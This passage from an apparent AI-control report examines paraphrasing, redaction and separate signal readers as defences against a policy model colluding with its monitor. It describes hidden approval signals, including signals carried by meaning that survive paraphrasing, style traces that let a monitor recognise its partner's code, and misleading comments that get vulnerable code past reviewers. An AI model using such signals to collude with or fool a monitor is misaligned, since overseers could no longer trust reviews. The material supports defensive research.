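| Construction of sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 | −21 |
| Additional content | 100% | 95% | 48 | 42 |
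| Slant on the facts | 100% | 100% | 28 | 30 |

Mild rewriting removed only the signal in sentence construction. Aggressive rewriting weakened all four signals in the text's form but hardly affected the two in its meaning. The gap became negative when the insider kept looking for a signal that was gone and did worse than the outsider, which used the finances. The 38% for word choice is below chance, perhaps because the rewriter tended to swap each of the two words for the other. A reader that reversed its answers would have been right 62% of the time.

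The largest gap in the table is partly an artefact of writing style. Summaries with the heading signal were longer and more hesitant than the ones the outsider had trained on, and the outsider tended to accept everything. When the researchers had the outsider first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, narrowing the gap from 52 points to about 35. An outsider should be familiar with the policy's ordinary style before it is compared with an insider.

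Aggressive rewriting also lost or changed relevant information in 16% of cases, compared with 3% for mild rewriting, according to a model that compared the originals with the rewritten versions. Exact figures became vague, and in one case the rewrite labeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the number, a twelvefold error.

Paraphrasing summaries without any signal lowered the outsider's accuracy only from 69% to 66%. But accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications it should have accepted and fell from 67% to 59% on those it should have rejected. The rewriter had blurred the details that justified a rejection. If the same happened in monitoring, paraphrasing would make the monitor approve more bad work, so a developer should measure recall on reworded flaws separately from overall accuracy.

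### Training the rewriter and giving the outsider time

A rewriter can close the gap by making the hidden information useless to the insider or by making it clear to the outsider. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to do the second by rewording the reasoning of the four-codeword model from the coin task. They rewarded it for a small gap and penalised it when the insider's answer changed, so it couldn't score well by deleting information.

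The trained rewriter nearly eliminated the gap. The outsider gained much more from the reworded text than from the original, and the insider gained about as much as before. Another rewriter, trained without the reward for a small gap, didn't have this effect, so the reward had evidently led the first rewriter to do something close to translating the text for the outsider.

Translating coded messages is useful when an honest person or model will read the result. It is less useful when the reader is a colluding monitor, because the translation still contains the request for approval. For that case, the developer should change the reward so that the insider's benefit falls to the outsider's level and the outsider's stays the same. The experiment didn't test this version. It also used one simple task and a code that the researchers had taught the model, so a rewriter trained on the red team's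 codes might not translate others.

Giving the outsider more time to think also narrowed the gap. The researchers made two open models keep reasoning about the two-codeword text by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. The longer the outsiders reasoned, the more often they worked out what the codewords meant. An honest monitor may therefore find simple codes if the developer lets it think for longer. However, this code was easy to guess, since two ordinary words stood for the two sides of a coin. More thinking would not recover a message that depends on a long random key.

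### Signals carried by meaning

A rewriter that keeps the meaning of a text also keeps any signal that the meaning carries. Suppose a task has K answers that are equally good but differ in meaning. For example, a report might illustrate its conclusion with any of eight cases. The policy can send a message by choosing one of them, and a faithful rewriter will preserve that choice. Even if the rewriter removes everything else, up to

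log₂ K bits

can get through. Eight answers allow three bits and two answers allow one, which is all that a request for approval needs.

The limit is lower if the policy also has to look innocent. If innocent policies choose answer i with probability pᵢ, a policy that matches those probabilities can convey at most −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits on average. For two answers that innocent policies choose 90% and 10% of the time, the limit is about 0.47 bits.

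A signal that uses a single two-way choice will also appear by accident in many innocent outputs. A long output lets the policy make more choices. Ten independent two-way choices give K = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and if innocent policies choose evenly, a particular combination will appear by accident in about one output in 1,024. Paraphrasing therefore protects better when the policy's answers are short and the task leaves it few choices. A developer can reduce K by specifying the output more closely.

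Zhou and May found that information carried by patterns in a model's reasoning steps often survives ordinary paraphrasing. They then told the paraphraser which kind of pattern carried the message and asked it to remove that pattern while keeping the rest of the meaning. On 198 difficult science questions, 89% to 99% of messages from three open models survived ordinary paraphrasing, but only 20% to 41% survived when the paraphraser was told what to remove.

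Those figures count whole messages, which averaged four or five bits, so they overstate the protection against a shorter signal. After the informed rewriting, 27% to 37% of individual bits were wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. A policy with only one bit to convey could repeat it in every step. If a reader misread 35% of the copies independently, a majority of five copies would still be right about 76% of the time. The test also covered only one kind of pattern.

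In informed rewriting, the developer can also use the red team's list to write the rewriter an instruction for each family of signals, such as to put independent points in a random order. But the rewriter must then be allowed to change things that a faithful paraphrase would keep, and some of those changes could matter. For example, the order of two steps in a program may be arbitrary, or it may be the flaw that the monitor has to find.

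### Self-recognition after rewording

Paraphrasing might also help when a monitor is lenient towards text that resembles its own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this with five open models. Each model answered questions about long passages and explained its answers, then, as a judge, chose between its own answer and another model's. The researchers focused mainly on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. They showed each pair in both orders and discarded inconsistent verdicts.

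Judges that recognised an answer as their own were more likely to prefer it even though it was wrong, with a correlation of 0.63. The researchers had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms to disguise who wrote it. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct answer more often.

Most of the effect of the swaps seems to come from disguising the author rather than from making the answers worse. The researchers showed the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair, and these judges' preferences changed much less. In a study of 500 examples, human raters also considered the original and altered versions equally good.

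Since two synonyms helped, Mahbub and Feng expected a full paraphrase to help more. They had each judge reword the other model's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. But the judges became better at recognising their own answers and more likely to prefer them when they were wrong. Even when the styles matched, a judge could still tell the answers apart by their content, and it favoured the one it agreed with.

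This is another reason not to let a monitor reword the texts it will judge. It also suggests that even a different rewriter would remove only part of the leniency. If the policy and monitor are copies of one model, the mistaken argument that led the policy to write a flaw may also mislead the monitor, and a paraphrase will preserve that argument. The evidence is indirect, because a monitor usually judges a single output without a competing answer to compare it with.

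The results for code are more encouraging. The researchers changed the style of programs written by two Llama models and checked that each new version behaved like the original on all the task's tests. The models recognised their own programs less often and judged more accurately when their own program was wrong. But these were short programming exercises with no hidden backdoors, so matching test results were better evidence of unchanged behaviour than they would be for a policy's output.

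Newer models may have less of this bias in some situations. Anthropic reports a test in which models rated the safety of an AI agent's actions after being told who had produced them. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured work labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism. But the labels didn't reflect who had really done the work, so the test measured the effect of being told the author, not the effect of recognising a familiar style.

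A model may also leave traces that are harder to remove than its favourite words. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) found that simple classifiers could use a model's activations to separate its own news summaries from human ones almost perfectly, even without the prompt. In another experiment, they added a signature to a model's text by shifting its activations while it wrote. Their detector could still recognise most of this text after a program paraphrased it several sentences at a time. They paraphrased only text with an added signature, so the natural traces might be easier to remove. A policy also can't normally shift its own activations this way.

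### Anthropic's paraphrase-and-retrain test

Anthropic uses paraphrasing to check whether a model hides useful information in its written reasoning. The method comes from *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025). It starts with a base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason at length:

1. Collect correct solutions, with their reasoning, from the model after reinforcement learning.
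2. Have another model paraphrase the reasoning.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrased reasoning.
4. Compare how well the two copies solve new problems.

If the original wording contained hidden steps that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. Roger applied the test to 10,000 math solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase them. The two copies solved almost the same share of problems. Copies trained to leave the reasoning empty, or to count to 3,000 in its place, did poorly, so the reasoning itself was useful.

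Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 with 9,000 mathematics solutions and a newer paraphraser, and again found very similar performance. It concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its reasoning on such problems. The solutions came from an earlier version of the model that had completed most of its reinforcement learning.

Anwar and colleagues object that either result would be ambiguous. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no hidden information, or it may have survived the paraphrase, as signals carried by meaning did in their loan summaries. The base model may also have failed to learn the code from a few thousand examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed hidden information or damaged the ordinary reasoning.

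Roger had anticipated several of these problems. The paraphraser followed rules for standardising the text and chose its words with some randomness, to make a code less likely to survive. It used common formatting to avoid making the text harder to learn. The paraphraser also doesn't have to remove all the hidden information for the result to be informative. If it destroyed a fifth of that information, and performance fell in proportion, all the hidden information together would contribute about five times the measured difference. A very small difference would still leave little room for hidden reasoning.

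The objection is also less serious for mathematics than for loan summaries, where there are many ways to slant the facts. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they planted their signals by direct training. A code that a model develops by itself might be messier and easier to destroy. Their experiments show that paraphrasing can fail to remove a signal, but not how often it would fail on reasoning from a real model.

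The test has a more basic limitation for collusion because it looks for hidden information that helps a model solve a problem, and a request for approval doesn't help the policy solve anything. A policy could put such a request in every solution without affecting the test's result. It could also leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning instead of encoding them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

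A developer can adapt the idea by comparing a monitor's verdicts on original and reworded work. Suppose the monitor approves 40% of flawed programs in the policy's own wording but only 15% after rewording, while a second monitor, from another developer, approves 16% of the originals and 17% of the reworded versions. Something in the policy's wording probably influenced the first monitor. The developer can make this comparison without knowing what the signal is. The test can't distinguish a signal from a monitor's bias toward its own style, and it will miss a signal carried by meaning, but a large difference would justify a closer look at both the policy and the monitor.

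## Redacting inputs and combining the defences

Ordinary software with fixed rules can do most of the deleting and standardising in redaction, which avoids using a second model that could preserve a signal or repair a flaw. But the rules remove only what their author thought of, and they may also remove something the monitor needs.

### Methods of redaction

The simplest method is to delete text that doesn't affect what a program does, such as comments and the description that accompanies a change. A policy can write almost anything there without breaking the program. Such text can also mislead a monitor that isn't colluding with the policy. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which AI code reviewers accepted 32 changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities and came with misleading text. Removing the description restored detection in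 16 cases, and also removing comments and the notes saved with each change restored it in 12 of the other 16. The reviewers had accepted the last four even without the misleading text.

Warning the monitor about misleading text works less well than filtering it out. *ALIBI* (2026) tested four vulnerability detectors against comments that made false claims about safety. With a warning in their instructions, three of the four still approved over 90% of the vulnerable code they had previously caught. When a filter screened the comments first, all four approved less than 3%. The test gave the filter an advantage, because the attacker could adapt to the warnings but not to the filter. Stronger models may also be harder to fool. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) mentions a 100-sample test by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

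Standardising keeps the program but replaces arbitrary choices with a fixed form. Software can rename every local variable v0, v1 and so on, and print the code in a single layout.

A developer can also list the fields the monitor needs and drop everything else, which keeps out any field nobody considered. If a policy proposes refunds, the monitor might receive only the order number, the amount and one of six standard reasons, without the policy's written explanation. The choice of reason can still carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, but the system can check the reason against the order. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) suggests choosing fields to suit each question, which nobody has tested yet. A reviewer would first judge the security of a change without seeing its description, then use the description to judge whether the code does what it should.

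### A function before and after redaction

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, wrote a program that standardises Python code. It deletes comments, docstrings (descriptions at the start of a function) and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function handles), renames local variables and reprints the code. This is a harmless function before such treatment:

```python
def total(invoices: list) -> float:
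    """Add up the unpaid invoices."""
    running_sum = 0

    # Ignore anything the customer has paid
    for invoice in invoices:
        if not invoice.paid:
            running_sum += invoice.amount
    return running_sum
```

And after:

```python
def total(v0):
    v1 = 0
    for v2 in v0:
        if not v2.paid:
            v1 += v2.amount
    return v1
```

Both versions give the same result. The names "total", "paid" and "amount" remain because other parts of the program may use them. The loop structure also remains, although the policy could have written the calculation as a single expression.

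| Signal family | After redaction |
|---|---|
| Layout | Gone |
| Word choice | Gone from comments and local names, but still possible in function names and in messages the program displays |
| Rewriting | Gone along with the comments and docstrings |
| Code structure | Mostly left, for example in the kind of loop or the order of independent steps |
| Generated text | Disrupted, but a code that used only the surviving tokens would still work |

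A developer can add rules to remove some of the remaining signals. For example, sorting the functions in a file would remove a signal based on their order, as long as the order does not affect how the program runs.

Barkhordar and Thapa applied their program to five models' solutions to 257 short exercises, and it didn't change whether any solution passed its tests. They then repeated 12 experiments in which a model had to say who wrote a piece of code. Ten of the results were close to chance. GPT-5, for instance, identified its own code in pairs with Grok 4 Fast's 82% of the time before redaction and 45% after. The other two results tracked a difference in length that redaction had not removed. Before redaction, Claude Haiku 4.5 also preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 12 percentage points more often than a neutral judge did, and this preference disappeared afterward.

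The redacted code still contained information about its authorship, and a simple trained classifier could tell GPT-5's code from other models' 93% to 96% of the time. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) likewise cites a classifier with about 93% accuracy on deliberately obscured code. More directly, Barkhordar and Thapa cite an experiment by Gardner-Challis and colleagues in which a monitor trained to recognise its partner's code still colluded effectively after the comments were removed. The exercises were also short, with solutions averaging 7 to 20 lines, and longer programs give a policy many more choices that redaction would preserve.

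Prose also carries traces of the model that wrote it. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) trained classifiers to identify which of eight models had written a text, where guessing would be 12.5% accurate. The classifiers were 81% accurate on the original texts. Accuracy fell to 67% after removing the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation, to 72% after a full paraphrase, and to 56% after both. Combining the methods therefore works better than using either alone, although a style made up of many small habits may be harder to erase than one deliberate mark.

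### What the monitor loses

If the policy had left out the check for paid invoices, the original function would contradict its docstring, but the redacted one would look like a correct function for adding up all invoices.

Models also rely on names to understand code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, on tasks such as summarising and completing programs. Performance generally fell when placeholders replaced the names, though less when nearby code contained the answer. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that without meaningful names, models described a program line by line instead of stating its purpose, and became worse at predicting its output. However, Shen and colleagues also found that misleading names made models more likely to give wrong answers, so standardising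 names removes one way to deceive the monitor.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) examined what a model needs to see to act as a judge, using seven public data sets and three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. In one test, the judges had to decide whether source documents supported each of 1,100 claims. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims left alone, so 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them, so using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing documents.

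In a test on 166 answers, the judges kept 98% of their recall when they saw only the three sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the target the researchers had set in advance. On news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, probably because the judge treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors.

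A badly informed judge can be worse than none if a system acts on its reports. In an instruction-following test, a judge saw only the responses, and a model revised them according to the judge's complaints. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. A model told to revise its work without any complaints reached 87%. In a smaller follow-up, the judge saw the user's general request but not the detailed requirements, and the share still fell by eight percentage points.

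Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the runs, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets, so the measurements are more useful than the theory behind them. In all these tests, the missing material was part of the system's input rather than its output. A developer can probably redact the policy's output heavily if the monitor still gets the task description, the requirements and any sources. The monitoring system should fetch these itself, because a copy supplied by the policy could contain a signal.

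Redaction can also make a model's answers worse. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, April 2026) studied ways to keep private information from companies that run AI models. One method replaces names, addresses and passwords with placeholders before a prompt leaves the user's computer. A small model answered the original and redacted versions of each prompt, and a judge chose the better answer. The judge preferred answers to the unredacted prompts in 78% of 50 comparisons on texts with personal details and 80% of 50 on files with passwords and keys. A judge from another model family preferred them 75% of the time, but in only 20 comparisons, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

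This study is about privacy, so it provides evidence on the information that redaction loses but not on collusion. It measured the quality of answers rather than the accuracy of verdicts. Two of its other results apply to any redaction by rule. The standard tools missed 80% of employee numbers, but missed none after the researchers added a rule for the numbers' format. And when a description identified someone by role and relationships, neither redaction nor rewording hid the person's identity. Paraphrasing similarly fails to remove a signal carried by meaning.

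A developer can measure how much redaction reduces the monitor's accuracy by running the monitor on unmarked work before and after redaction. Suppose it catches 400 of 500 flawed programs in their original form and 365 after redaction, missing 50 it had caught and catching 15 it had missed. The 50 newly missed programs are worth reading. Turning off one redaction rule at a time will show which rule hid each flaw, and the developer can then decide whether that rule removes enough signals to justify the missed flaws. Running the monitor on sound programs before and after redaction gives the change in false alarms.

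### One reader for signals and another for the work

Paraphrasing and redaction destroy the signals that a trained monitor should report. A monitor that reads only cleaned text may report almost nothing, even if the policy leaves a signal in every output. The developer could then mistake the lack of reports for good behaviour.

One remedy uses two readers. A signal reader checks the raw text for marks, and a judge reads the cleaned text and decides whether the work is sound. The system lets work through only if the judge approves it and the signal reader reports nothing.

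The signal reader should not be able to approve anything. If it colludes, it can then fail to report a signal, but it can't overrule the judge. The results in *ALIBI* suggest that this rule matters. When detectors analysed the code alone before seeing the comments, the attack's success fell from 91% to zero on one of them. On another, where several models debated the first analysis and could reverse it, success fell only from 100% to 96%. The signal reader's reports should also go to a person or a separate log rather than to the judge, because a report that quotes a mark would give the judge the signal that cleaning had removed.

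This arrangement also lets the developer use different models for the two jobs. A copy of the policy is the model most likely to know the policy's signalling code, so after training it may be the best signal reader. A model from another developer could be the judge, although it may be less skilled at finding flaws, or using it may raise concerns about confidential code.

Adding a second reader costs more to run and raises more false alarms. If each reader wrongly stops 1% of innocent outputs, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 2%, which is a serious burden when signals are rare. Cleaning also leaves a gap in the review, because the judge never sees the deleted text but people still receive it. In some programming languages, comments can contain compiler instructions or make a security scanner skip a line. Someone has to check these comments in the raw text, or the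 system has to delete them from the version that goes live.

### Training on cleaned text

The judge needs training on cleaned text because cleaned programs differ from the ones it normally reads, and a threshold set on raw text may give a different false-alarm rate on cleaned text. Training may recover only part of the lost performance, since the fine-tuning methods that Shen and colleagues tried did not remove models' dependence on names. Some signals survive cleaning in an altered form, and the judge should report those too.

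The developer can clean every example in the four-cell data set and train the judge on both the original and cleaned versions, which turns 1,000 examples into 2,000. If the cleaned examples were all innocent, the judge could learn that cleaned text never contains a signal.

The labels need checking again after cleaning. If 500 of the original examples have a mark and it is still usable in 150 of them after cleaning, the judge should report a signal for those 150 and none for the other 350. Cleaning may make a marked program identical to its unmarked twin, and opposite labels on the same text would only teach the judge to guess.

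### The risk that remains

Suppose the trained monitor misses 20% of signals in raw text, and paraphrasing leaves 30% of signals usable. A signal gets through both defences if the monitor misses it and paraphrasing leaves it intact. If these failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%.

But the share of signals that get through both defences could be anywhere from zero, if paraphrasing removes every signal the monitor misses, to 20%, if it removes none of them. The developer cannot work out where in this range the share lies from the two failure rates alone. These figures are also not the share of bad work that the system approves, because a signal that gets through does harm only if the judge acts on it.

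*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail at once in 10% of cases, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for a related problem, in which one model writes flawed code and another fails to notice. It builds on work by Eckhardt and Lee on why separately written programs fail together. For signals, let m(s) be the chance that the monitor misses signal s, and c(s) the chance that s survives cleaning. If the two failures are independent for any given signal, the share that gets through is

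E[m(s)c(s)] = E[m(s)] × E[c(s)] + Cov(m(s), c(s)).

E is the average over signals. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the signals that are harder for the monitor to find are also harder to remove. Two equally common families show the effect:

| | Monitor misses | Cleaning leaves | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Family B | 35% | 55% | 19.25% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 9.75% |

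The averages are the same as before and failures are independent within each family, but 9.75% of signals get through instead of 6%. A policy that always chose family B would get 19.25% of its signals through.

There are reasons to expect the signal monitor and the paraphraser to miss some of the same signals. Ghanem describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Models that share training data may have even more in common, and Ghanem cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Nobody has measured the overlap for these two defences, and it could be small for some families of signals. A message hidden in the pattern of tokens may be nearly impossible for the monitor to find but easy for the paraphraser to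 destroy, while a signal carried by the choice of loop may survive paraphrasing but be easy for the monitor to report.

To measure the overlap, the developer can put each held-out signal through both defences separately. The signal reader sees the raw outputs, and the developer records whether it reports the signal. The developer then cleans the same outputs and repeats the red team's acceptance test, in which a reader that knows the signal shows whether it still works. For 100 signals, the results might be:

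| | Cleaning removes it | Cleaning leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports it | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Monitor misses it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Twelve signals get through, twice the six expected if the defences failed independently. Ghanem calls the same ratio for a builder and a verifier the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the maximum with these failure rates is 3.3. Even if the 100 signals were a random sample, the true share that gets through could be between about 7% and 20%. To narrow this range, the developer needs more signals, not just more outputs, and preferably enough to fill a separate table for each family.

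If a single monitor reads only cleaned text, the developer should measure how often it misses the signals that survive cleaning, rather than use its miss rate on raw text. If 30% of signals survive and the monitor misses 40% of those, the risk that a signal goes undetected is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%.

The table also shows where more work would help. A new redaction rule that removed six of the 12 signals in the bottom row would halve the risk. Removing six of the 18 signals that the monitor already reports would reduce the number of surviving signals equally, but all 12 in the bottom row would still get through.
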